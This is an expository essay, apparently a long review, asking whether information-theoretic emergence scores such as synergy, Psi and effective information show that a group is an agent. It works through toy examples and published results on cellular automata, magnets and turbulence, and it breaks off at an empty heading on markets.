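# Do high emergence scores show that a group is an agent?

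## What an emergence score measures and what an agent is

An emergence score is a statistical measure of how much information a whole system provides beyond what its parts provide when taken one at a time. Researchers compute these scores from records of behaviour, such as the positions of birds in a flock or the moves of AI agents working on a shared task. The measures come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. An agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal. People are agents, and some groups may be too. The philosopher Christian List (2021) counts certain corporations, courts and states as agents.

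The disputed inference is that a group is an agent because it scores high on emergence. The two steps of this inference come from different papers. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about an outcome that they do not carry separately. They do not claim that a system that passes this test is an agent. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) connect emergence to agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, but without computing a score. They hold that interaction among language models, tools and people can give the system as a whole "a type of (collective) agency".

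A reader could draw the inference by combining the two papers, but they use "emergence" in different senses. Miehling and colleagues use it for capabilities that the whole has and no component has. They suggest that a model could build up causal reasoning by using tools to probe its surroundings and correct its predictions, and that agents could catch one another's errors by sharing their confidence in an answer. They support this mostly by analogy with child development and neuroscience, report no experiment of their own, and say that none of it happens automatically. Even when a team does outdo each of its members, it may do so just by pooling what they separately know, which is a gain in capability without any synergy in the sense of Riedl and Rosas.

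It would be convenient if a high emergence score showed that a group is an agent, because an auditor could then find collective agents by running a statistic over activity logs, without first having to guess their goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe the worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member. A developer who tested the members one by one could miss such goals. In a small example from Miehling and colleagues, a person sets a task, and one AI agent breaks it up and hands a subgoal to a second agent. Together the two agents now have some freedom to choose goals, which neither had alone. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the original instruction controls what the last agent does. List also asks whether humans are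 always responsible for what group agents and AI systems do.

### Bits, synergy and redundancy

Information theory starts from uncertainty, which it counts in bits. A fair coin toss holds one bit, because one yes/no question settles it. A fair die holds log₂ 6, or about 2.59 bits. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, sets beside it a loaded die that lands on two in two throws out of three and on each other face once in fifteen. That die holds only about 1.69 bits, because a gambler who knows the bias is less often surprised. Shannon's formula averages the surprise of each outcome, log₂(1/p), over all the outcomes:

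H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Suppose a friend looks at a rolled fair die and reports only whether the number is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, and the uncertainty falls from 2.59 bits to 1.59, so the mutual information between the report and the face is one bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

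Varley stresses that information theory does not take into account what a message means. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, add that one can measure mutual information between two parts of a system without assuming that either sends the other anything. They interpret it as the strength of the evidence that the two parts are coupled. A number of bits for a flock therefore measures how well an observer can guess one thing from another, and does not show whether the birds communicate or want anything.

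Two sources can carry information about a target synergistically, meaning only when taken together, or redundantly, meaning that each carries the same information. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) illustrates this with very small systems. Suppose the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Knowing either bit alone leaves the target at even odds, but knowing both determines it, so the whole bit of information about the target is synergy. If both sources are instead copies of the target, either one is enough to determine it, so the bit of information is redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. An encrypted letter and a second letter with the key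 convey the message synergistically, while two letters with the same plain text convey it redundantly.

Williams and Beer built these ideas into partial information decomposition (PID), which divides the information that sources carry about a target. For two sources, PID has four terms: redundancy, the unique information of each source, and synergy.

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

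I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

Shannon's theory supplies the three quantities on the left, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the two separate informations from the joint information gives Syn − Red, so the classical quantities fix the difference between synergy and redundancy but not the size of either. In the XOR and copy cases, the sizes are still determined if no term may be negative. Neither XOR input carries any information alone, so the redundancy is zero and the synergy must be one bit. In the last row below, the equations no longer determine the sizes.

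| Target | Source 1 alone | Source 2 alone | Both together | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit of synergy |
| One bit, with a copy in each source | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit of redundancy |
| Two independent bits, both copied into the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Disputed |

In the disputed case, the equations imply only that synergy and redundancy are equal. The obvious answer is that both are zero and each source contributes one unique bit. The redundancy measure that Williams and Beer proposed gives one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy, and critics soon objected that two independent sources can hardly share information. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then and report no consensus.

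The disputed case also arises in a group of two agents that ignore each other, each repeating its own randomly chosen move. Their present moves are the sources, and their joint next move is the target. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that each source alone provides about the target. Under this rule, the pair has one bit of synergy although the agents have never interacted. Riedl and Rosas, who use the rule, note that it can yield redundancy between uncorrelated sources. A synergy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the redundancy rule used to calculate it.

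More effort is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no decomposition can keep three ordinary properties of mutual information at once: no term is negative, the chain rule holds, and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. Under the chain rule, information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first. Researchers who want to split up mutual information must therefore give up one of these properties, and they differ over which.

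The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of variables that, according to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is impractical to compute for six or more. Studies of larger groups therefore use shortcuts, such as averages over pairs or the score Ψ (psi), which is how much a group-level quantity predicts about its own future minus how much each part predicts about that future.

### Macro variables

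A group-level quantity of this kind is a macro variable, a quantity computed from the states of all the parts. Examples are a flock's centre of mass and the total of the guesses that a team submits. Mediano and colleagues require a macro variable to be supervenient on the parts, which means that it is a function of their present states, possibly with some noise added. The centre of mass meets this requirement because the positions of all the birds determine it completely.

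A macro variable can count as predicting something the parts do not because the score compares it with the parts taken singly (or in small subsets), not with all of them together. XOR again gives an example, in which the macro variable is whether two bits differ. At each step, both bits are redrawn at random, except that they must differ if they differed before and match if they matched. The macro variable then predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth one bit, while either bit alone predicts nothing about that value. Someone who knew both bits could predict it just as well, because the two bits together determine the macro variable. This system scores as high as any system with a one-bit macro variable can, even though it consists only of two bits and a rule for redrawing them.

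### Three conceptions of agency

Whether a high score could count as evidence of agency depends on what agency is, and the literature is divided on that. The interpretive conception comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the intentional stance towards a thing is to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. List (2026), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes a definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Physics can predict the motion of planets and the diffusion of heat without the stance, but economics and history could hardly proceed without it. List reports the common objection that this makes agency depend on the observer, and prefers to ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues apply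 a similar behavioural test to groups, but point out that anything can pass it if treated as indifferent among all outcomes, because whatever it does then counts as optimal. Such a description fits any behaviour and predicts nothing, so the definition relies on the words "usefully and voluminously" to exclude it.

The functional conception defines an agent by the jobs its states do. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes the version in *Group Agency*, a 2011 book by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how it requires them to be. It can also process both and act when the world doesn't match what its motivational states specify. A company might meet these conditions through its accounts, its targets and its management. Miehling and colleagues use a related view, which they call functional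 agency. On their view, a system generates actions towards an objective, has some model of what its actions lead to, and adapts when the relation between actions and outcomes changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree, but a thermostat falls short because it keeps switching the heating in the same way even if the effects of switching change. Their definition requires only that the system have freedom over its means, so somebody else may set the objective.

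On the organisational conception, an agent is an individual that keeps itself going and whose norms are its own. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the requirements from Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 account as individuality, asymmetry in dealings with the environment, and normativity. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium that swims towards it because the bacterium would stop existing without it, and no designer had to decide that. The best way to predict a chess program is to suppose that it wants to win, and it has something like a representation of the board, so it does fairly well on the other two conceptions, at least within chess. But it falls short on the organisational conception, because its goal of winning came from its makers and it carries on just the same after a defeat.

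Synergy is not part of any of these conceptions, but it could still be evidence of agency, just as a symptom can be evidence of a disease without being part of its definition. If a group did pursue a goal of its own, some group-level quantity might well follow a steadier course than any member's behaviour would suggest, and a score could detect that. But this link would need support from argument or evidence, and the two-bit example gets a top score without having a goal or anything to maintain.

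### A group of agents and a group that is an agent

The inference may be appealing partly because the groups in question so often consist of agents. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run for the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. Saying that "the crowd" wanted to stay dry is just shorthand for these individual wants. The people's movements are still strongly interdependent, because they share a cause. A statistic that registered this interdependence would be correct, but it would not have detected an agent beyond the individual people.

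Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the opposite case, a standard machine learning design with two components, an actor and a critic. The actor picks actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to make its ratings match the actual reward. Neither aims at the reward, yet the pair behaves as a single agent that maximises it. The safety worry is about this kind of goal, which belongs to the whole and to neither component. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the single-agent description is a faithful simplification of the two-part model, based on how the combined system would choose under different conditions. They do not use an emergence score.

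## What the formulas establish and what they leave out

The score Ψ belongs to a theory of "causal emergence" that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) set out in *Reconciling emergences*. They imagine a scientist who measures every part of a system at regular intervals without knowing in advance how the system works. The scientist computes a macro variable V from the parts and wants to know whether V helps to predict the system's future in a way that no part does by itself. Rosas and colleagues call V causally emergent if it has unique information, in the sense of PID, about the later state of the system:

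Un(V; X′ | X) > 0

X is the present state of all the parts, and X′ is their state at some later time. The comparison is again only with individual parts. Emergence of order k requires information that no group of k or fewer parts has, so a higher k sets a stricter test, but Mediano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most empirical results up to then used k = 1.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent macro variable, V, exactly when its parts carry synergy about their joint future. They divide this synergy into two kinds. In "downward causation", V has unique information about what a particular part will do next. In causal decoupling, V has unique information about its own next value, and no single part carries that information either before or after. If V is decoupled and has no unique information about any single part's future, they call it "a sort of statistical ghost".

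### Tests that need only pairs of variables

Rosas and colleagues offer three quantities that avoid the choice of a redundancy rule and use only the mutual information between two variables at a time:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V; Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V; Xⱼ′)

Δ (delta), the measure of downward predictability, is calculated like Ψ but for the future of a single part, the one that gives the largest difference. Γ (gamma) is the number of bits that V gives about the part it predicts best. If Ψ is above zero, V is causally emergent. If Δ is above zero, V shows "downward causation" as defined above. If Ψ is above zero and Γ is exactly zero, V is causally decoupled.

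A positive score is sufficient because the sum already counts everything the parts carry separately. If V predicts more than this total, the surplus must come from parts in combination. A positive score is not necessary, though, as some very small systems show.

### Three random bits

The example of the two bits that kept matching or differing also works with three bits. Let V be the parity of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the start, all eight strings are equally likely. At each step, the system moves at random to one of the four strings with the same parity as the present one. From 110, for example, it can go to 000, 011, 101 or 110. The present parity fixes the next parity, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. A single bit gives no information about the parity, because the other two are as likely to match as to differ, so every term in the sum is zero and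 Ψ = 1.

The parity also gives no information about any single bit at the next step, since each position holds a 1 in exactly two of the four permitted strings. So Δ and Γ are both zero, and the parity counts as causally decoupled. If the system keeps its parity only 90% of the time, the next parity is uncertain by about 0.47 bits, and Ψ falls to about 0.53. Adding more bits makes the emergence stricter, since even someone who knew ninety-nine of a hundred bits could not predict the parity, but it doesn't make the system any more interesting.

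Rosas and colleagues also describe a system in which the first bit's next value equals the present parity and the other bits are set by coin tosses. With three bits, V predicts the first bit's next value perfectly and no single bit predicts it, so Δ = 1. But Ψ = 0, because the two coin tosses make the next parity random. The parity meets the definition of causal emergence because it has unique information about the first bit's next value, but a researcher who computed only Ψ would miss this.

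A researcher can also miss emergence by choosing the wrong macro variable. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method requires choosing this variable in advance. In the system that keeps its parity, choosing the majority value instead of the parity would give a Ψ of only about 0.05.

Redundancy causes a further problem, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it. For example, suppose three team members all know whether the plan is A or B, and each also holds a private bit. The plan stays the same from day to day, while the private bits change at random except that their parity stays fixed. If V consists of the plan and the parity, it predicts two bits about its own future. Each member predicts the plan, which is one bit, so the sum is three. Ψ is therefore −1, even though no member can predict the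 parity. Rosas and colleagues accept that a negative Ψ is inconclusive for this reason, which matters for groups whose members all act in the same way.

### Emergence without interaction

Ψ can be positive even when the members of a group have never interacted. Suppose two strangers who have never met each toss a coin once and, depending on the result, wear a red hat or a blue hat every day from then on. Over many such pairs, one person's hat gives no information about whether the two hats match, but whether they match today determines whether they will match tomorrow. So Ψ is 1 bit and Γ is zero, which makes the matching of the hats both causally emergent and causally decoupled.

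| System | Macro variable | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits that keep their parity | Parity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, keeping it 90% of the time | Parity | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Three bits that always keep their parity | Majority value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit becomes the parity, others random | Parity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Team with a shared plan and private bits | Plan and parity | −1 | −2 | 1 |
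| Two strangers with fixed hats | Whether the hats match | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The strangers are like two agents who each repeat their own randomly chosen move, where the amount of synergy depends on the redundancy rule. Ψ involves no such rule, but it does not settle the dispute in favour of synergy, because the proof that a positive Ψ implies emergence assumes that synergy about a target cannot grow when the target loses detail. The hats carry one bit of synergy about whether they match, so on this assumption they must carry at least one bit of synergy about the pair of hats. Anyone who thinks that two independent copies involve no synergy has to reject the assumption, and then the proof no longer applies.

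The score also depends on what counts as a part. One can describe the parity-keeping system just as completely by its first two bits and its parity. The parity is then one of the parts and predicts V′ on its own, so Ψ drops from 1 to 0 although the system has not changed. Mediano and colleagues regard this as natural in a theory about wholes and parts. The parts are fairly obvious in a flock, but in a team of AI agents the researcher has to decide whether a model, its memory and its tools are one part or three, and the score can change with that decision.

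### Where a goal would have to appear

None of these systems wants anything. The formulas contain only the present and later values of the parts and of V, and how often these values occur together. To represent a goal, they would need a ranking of outcomes, which mutual information does not include. Suppose V records whether a firm is solvent or bankrupt. Swapping the two labels throughout the record would leave every term in Ψ unchanged, because mutual information depends only on how reliably one value goes with another.

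Success can even lower the score. Let V record whether a team is on target. V is perfectly predictable if the team always stays where it is, on target or off, and also if it alternates between the two at every step. If the team gets back on target from any position, V′ is always "on target", so V has no uncertainty to reduce and Ψ is zero.

A researcher could choose a macro variable that refers to a goal, such as the group's distance from a destination. The researcher has then supplied the goal, and a high score shows that the distance is predictable, whether the group is moving toward the destination or away from it.

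The formulas also have no term for an environment, since all the X variables belong to the system. Rosas and colleagues contrast their theory with a measure by Chang and colleagues, which separates a subsystem from its environment and requires information to flow from the environment into the macro variable. They leave extending their own theory to agents in an environment for future work. The formulas don't locate a system's boundary either, since the researcher decides whose behaviour to record. For example, the two strangers count as a system only because somebody recorded their hats in the same table.

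The formulas leave out goals even when the system undoubtedly has them. Besides the Game of Life and simulated flocks, Rosas and colleagues analysed recordings from macaques performing a reaching task. They trained a program to estimate the position of the right wrist from 64 electrodes on the left side of the brain, and used this estimate as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was about 1.28 and Γ was about 0.05. The calculation used only the electrode signals and estimated wrist positions, and did not include what the monkey was reaching for.

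### Prediction and causation

Despite their names, "causal emergence" and "downward causation" scores computed from purely observational data do not establish what causes what. Another version of the three-bit example shows why. Suppose a hidden machine stores one parity and, at each step, sends a random string with that parity to three displays, which show what they receive. The displays have exactly the same statistics as the original parity-keeping system, with Ψ = 1 and Γ = 0. The two systems differ only when someone intervenes. Flipping one bit by hand in the original system reverses the parity of every later string, but flipping one display has no later effect, because the next string comes from the machine.

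A hidden driver can also produce what looks like downward causation. Suppose the machine sends three random bits, stores their parity, and sends that parity to the first display at the next step. Δ is then 1, although the displays as a group have no influence on the first display. Three AI agents could produce the same pattern if they relay instructions from a scheduler that is missing from the logs.

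Rosas and colleagues write that with observational data, causality has to mean predictive ability, the sense associated with the economist Clive Granger. Mediano and colleagues add that the formulas stay the same if the probabilities come from experiments. Given some further conditions, a researcher can then interpret the result in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who defines a cause by what changes when someone intervenes to set it. The two interpretations agree if the researcher has measured every relevant variable, so Mediano and colleagues attribute any gap to incomplete measurement rather than to the theory. That seems fair to the theory, but it doesn't help a researcher who has only the logs.

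### Effective information

Erik Hoel's rival theory builds the interventions into the score. Hoel (2016) uses effective information in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*. To calculate it, a researcher takes a model of the system, sets it to each of its n possible states equally often, and finds the mutual information between the chosen state and the one that follows. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) writes it as a product:

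EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state leads to one successor with certainty, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successor. Under the theory, causal emergence occurs when a coarser description, which merges several states into one, has more effective information than the detailed description.

*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) describes a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it stays where it is. Its effective information is about 0.54 bits, or 18% of the three-bit maximum for eight states. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit.

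Because the researcher sets the states, a hidden driver should no longer mislead anyone if the model is right, but that is a lot to assume. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) assume that they know every transition probability and that there are no hidden confounders. For ten agents with two possible moves each, a researcher would need to know what follows each of 1,024 joint states. This might be possible with software agents that can restart from any state, but hardly with a market.

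### The dispute over the interventions

The rise from 0.54 bits to 1 in Dewhurst's example comes entirely from a change in the interventions. In the detailed description, seven of the eight interventions put the system in the group of seven states. In the coarse description, half do. If the researcher kept the seven-to-one proportion, the coarse description would also have 0.54 bits. Rosas and colleagues point out more generally that grouping states can never increase mutual information, so the macro level can score higher only if the calculation changes the distribution of interventions. They also object that setting all states equally often may count transitions that the system never makes.

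Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that merging states can make an intervention ambiguous. For example, HDL and LDL cholesterol can have opposing effects on health, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type rises. Hoel's theory removes the ambiguity by averaging over the merged states, a step Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary. One of the paper's reviewers was less worried, because merging causes that cancel out should lower the effective information anyway.

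They also object that the result depends on whether states are merged before or after calculating where the system goes over several steps. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself. If states 1 and 2 are merged into A with equal weights, A leads to A half of the time, so the coarse model gives a one in four chance of still being in A after two steps. In the detailed model, the system is certain to have left A by then. Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging and to a uniform distribution that does not come from the system itself.

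Hoel defends the uniform distribution by arguing that each scale needs its own interventions. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, one compares the switch up with the switch down, without weighting the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms produce each one. Hoel also objects to scores based on mutual information, such as Ψ, because they depend on which states the system happens to visit.

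A variant of another example from Rosas and colleagues supports this complaint. Suppose three bits keep the same parity from step to step, and the first bit is set to that parity at each step. From a random start, Ψ and Δ are both 1. After one step the first bit always equals the parity and can predict it alone, so both scores fall to 0 and stay there, although the rule hasn't changed. The cholesterol reviewer sensibly proposed using Hoel's approach for questions about what a mechanism could do, and approaches like that of Rosas and colleagues for questions about what a system actually does.

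The 2025 version of Hoel's theory drops the factor log₂ n and compares determinism minus degeneracy across scales. Hoel reports that gains at the macro level can now appear even with the observed distribution at both levels, and Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. In Dewhurst's example, with interventions in the proportion of seven to one at both levels, the new score still rises from 0.18 at the micro level to 0.54 at the macro level. But both descriptions have the same 0.54 bits. The score rises because it divides them by a maximum of three bits at the micro level and only one bit, for two states, at the macro level. The critics were, in effect, asking whether such a gain is extra causation or a change of units.

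Hoel discarded coarse descriptions whose dynamics did not match those of the detailed model. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check later the same year, saying that it made no significant difference, but they did not show the data. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a different remedy from later work, which also requires the macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy.

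Dewhurst's main objection is the philosophical one that anyone who intervenes on a macro variable also intervenes on the parts, so the gain lies in the description and adds no causal power to the system. In an earlier post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had taken Hoel to be saying that reductionism is false. Hoel answered in *A primer on causal emergence* that this misunderstood the theory.

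In the 2025 paper, Hoel grants that macro states can be reduced to micro states but denies that prediction from the parts amounts to causation. If a thermostat reads 20 °C, someone who knew the position of every particle in the room could predict the reading. But many other arrangements would have given the same reading, so the temperature was necessary for it and the exact arrangement was not.

This argument may matter less for groups than it seems to. Dewhurst suggests that Hoel's macro states are "real patterns" in Dennett's sense, meaning higher-level descriptions that capture regularities more efficiently than detailed ones do. On the interpretive conception, agency also depends on usefulness for prediction, so a gain only in description would not count against a group's being an agent. But attributing beliefs and desires to the group would still have to help predict the pattern, and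 effective information does not measure whether it does.

### Interventions without goals

Hoel's formula has terms for the reliability of the transitions, their overlap and the number of states, but like Ψ it has no term for a goal. Any rule that gives each state its own certain successor has the maximum effective information, whichever state leads to which. Jansma and Hoel deliberately build emergent systems from simple rings of states, in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8. For two separate rings of four states, determinism minus degeneracy is about 0.76. Merging each ring into a single state raises it to 1, so the system counts as causally emergent, although it only cycles through the states of a ring.

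The team that always gets back on target scores as badly on effective information as it did on Ψ. If every state leads to the same successor, determinism and degeneracy are both 1, and the effective information is zero. To an observer, the team's consistent return would look like strong evidence of a goal, especially if it took a different route each time someone blocked the old one. An experimenter could test for a goal by changing the team's circumstances and watching whether it found another way to the same result. Calculating effective information instead involves resetting the system's own state and measuring how distinct the consequences are.

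## Scores in physical systems, cellular automata and markets

An emergence score with no term for a goal could still be good evidence of agency if systems without goals seldom scored high. Published results can be used to check this. Researchers have computed such scores for magnets, computer-generated patterns, turbulent fluids and financial markets, usually for other purposes such as predicting phase transitions or studying crashes. Hardly anyone thinks a magnet or a turbulent fluid has a goal, so these systems can serve as controls. Markets are a harder case because traders do have goals.

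### Cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a ring of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, and each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three bits have eight possible combinations, and a rule sets the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2018), in *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation*, ran these rules on rings of up to 17 cells from every possible starting state and measured how much the most informative group of L cells reveals about one other cell at the same moment. Redundancy dominates if a few cells already reveal most of the available information, and synergy dominates if only large groups reveal much. Rules 60 and 90 were the most synergistic. Two steps after a random start on a ring of 17, any 15 cells reveal nothing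 about a sixteenth, but any 16 determine the seventeenth exactly.

The explanation is parity again. Under Rule 90, a cell's next state is the XOR of its two neighbours, so each old cell contributes to exactly two new ones. The number of 1s on the ring is therefore even from the first step onwards. On a ring of 17 cells, the states are otherwise completely random.

One widely used score for such cases is O-information, written Ω (omega), a single number for the balance of redundancy and synergy among N variables:

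Ω = (N − 2) H(X) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except the j-th. Three copies of one fair bit give Ω = +1, which indicates redundancy, and two fair bits with their XOR give −1, which indicates synergy. The 17 cells under Rule 90 give −15, the lowest possible for 17 binary variables. But their Ψ is zero if parity is the macro variable, because the parity never changes.

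An O-information value near zero is also ambiguous. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) explains that it can mean either little interdependence of any kind or strong redundancy and strong synergy that cancel out. For example, a system made up of the three copies and the three XOR bits has an Ω of exactly zero.

Rule 232 gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The ring settles into stable blocks within a few steps, and Rosas and colleagues found that redundancy dominates. They found the same for other rules that settle into fixed states or short cycles, while synergy dominated in most of the chaotic rules. To a casual observer, Rule 232 probably looks more like a group reaching a decision than Rule 90 does, so anyone using the synergy score to find agents would rank the two in the wrong order.

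In *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013) studied how a cell's next state is predicted by three sources, namely the cell's own recent history and each of its two neighbours. They used Williams and Beer's redundancy rule to separate the information that at least one source provides by itself from the information that only combinations provide. The results below are in bits.

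| Rule | Type | From single sources | Synergy, history of 16 steps | Synergy, history of 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Chaotic | 0.273 | 0.551 | 0.691 |
| 22 | Chaotic | 0.188 | 0.747 | 0.916 |
| 30 | Chaotic | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| 54 | Complex | 0.705 | 0.292 | 0.860 |
| 110 | Complex | 0.689 | 0.298 | 0.899 |

In Rule 30, a cell takes the state of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, which happens three times out of four. Someone who sees only the left neighbour can therefore guess the cell's next state with 75% accuracy, which corresponds to 0.189 bits of information. Neither of the other two cells gives any information on its own. All three together determine the next state, so the remaining 0.811 bits are synergy. The score reflects how well Rule 30 scrambles its input, which is also why people have used it to generate pseudo-random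 numbers.

Cutting the history to one step roughly triples the synergy for Rules 54 and 110. These rules produce regular backgrounds with patterns moving across them, and a long record of one cell is often enough to predict the background. With a short record, an observer also needs the neighbours, so the same regularity counts as synergy. Lizier and colleagues argue that only the long history properly separates stored information from combined information. A comparison of two teams could therefore rate one as more synergistic only because its log is shorter.

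The Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton in which some small patterns, called "particles", persist and in some cases travel across the grid. In their 2020 paper on causal emergence, Rosas and colleagues put two particles facing each other on a board of 15 by 15 cells, varied their types and positions at random, and ran the board for 1,000 steps. The 225 cells were the parts, and the macro variable recorded which types of particle were present, regardless of position. This variable carried 0.99 bits of information about its own later value, and Ψ was 0.58, so the board met the criterion for emergence. Γ was only 0.009, which suggests that the particle types are almost causally decoupled from the cells.

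Subtracting 0.58 from 0.99 leaves 0.41 bits as the total from all the cells taken one at a time, or about 0.002 bits per cell. The amount per cell is small because a particle can start almost anywhere, so knowing that one particular cell is on gives very little information about which particle it belongs to. The positive score reflects a real regularity, since the types before a collision help to predict the types after it, but it also depends partly on the choice of a macro variable that ignores position.

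### Magnets

The two-dimensional Ising model is a simplified magnet made of a grid of spins that point up or down. Each spin tends to line up with its four nearest neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. Above a critical temperature the grid has no overall direction, and below it most spins point the same way.

Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions*, simulated a 512 by 512 grid of spins at 50 temperatures around the critical temperature. They measured the redundancy and synergy in the information that two neighbours on opposite sides of a spin carry about it. Redundancy was greatest at the critical temperature, but synergy peaked above it, in the disordered phase. This held both for information about the spin's present state and for information about its next state given its present state, and the peak was much more pronounced for the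 next state.

A small calculation suggests why the peak falls there. Suppose a spin copies its two neighbours when they agree and takes a random direction when they disagree. If the neighbours are independent of each other, one gives 0.19 bits of information about the spin and both together give 0.5. The synergy is then 0.31 bits if redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two single amounts, as in one of the two methods Marinazzo and colleagues used. If the neighbours always agree, the second adds nothing to the first and the synergy is zero. Cooling a magnet makes each spin depend more on its neighbours, which raises the synergy, but it also makes the neighbours more alike, which eventually lowers it. The synergy therefore peaks before the spins come close to sharing a common direction.

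Marinazzo and colleagues got the same result from a second decomposition and called it robust. But Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, found nearly the reverse with their own measure. On a 128 by 128 grid of spins, with the left and right neighbours as sources, synergy reached its minimum near the critical temperature and was negative there. Their measure compares how much the real neighbours reveal about the target with how much imaginary neighbours would reveal if each had the same individual relation to the target but they were otherwise independent of each other. Near the critical temperature, the real neighbours largely duplicate one another, so they reveal less than the imaginary pair would, which makes synergy negative.

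The results changed again when Lyu and colleagues chose another target. This time the sources were two adjacent spins, and the target was how strongly the spins in a small surrounding window were aligned, sorted into low, medium and high. Synergy was slightly negative below the critical temperature, rose sharply near it and was the largest term above it. They interpret the rise as a marker of emergent collective order. But both experiments used the same magnet, so a researcher could report that synergy collapses at the transition or that it rises sharply there, depending on the target.

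Lyu and colleagues also applied nine decompositions to one tiny system with two sources and a target. Half the time all three are 0, and otherwise exactly one source is 1 and the target is 1. The synergy ranged from 0.292 to 0.689 bits depending on the decomposition. With a threshold of half a bit, for example, the same system would have "high" synergy under four of the decompositions but not under the other five.

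### Turbulence

In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass their energy to them, a process called the energy cascade. Lozano-Durán, Arranz and Ling (2023), in *Information-theoretic causality and applications to turbulence*, analysed this process in a simulated flow. They measured the rate of energy transfer at four length scales, averaged over the whole volume, and calculated how much information the four signals gave about each signal a little later. Most of the information was redundant or unique, and little was synergistic. The unique information ran from each scale to the next smaller one and never back up, as one would expect if the large eddies drive the small ones. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, reached the same conclusion with a later method.

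So a system without a goal does not automatically score high, even one as complicated as turbulence. The low score may partly reflect the choice of variables, though. Each signal is already a macro variable, an average over the entire fluid, and the averaging could have removed any synergy among individual eddies.

Lozano-Durán and colleagues also compared a fluid's speed near a wall with its speed farther out. The outer layer was the main influence on the inner one, and they describe the synergy between the two as lower but "still significant". However, the two signals left 99% of the uncertainty about the inner layer's future unexplained. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same percentage unexplained in wind-tunnel data. Their method divides each kind of information by the total the signals provide, so the shares add up to 1. On that scale, a synergy of 0.3 in the wind tunnel would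 account for only about 0.3% of the uncertainty. Without the 99% figure, a reader could easily mistake the 0.3 for a strong collective effect.

### Markets

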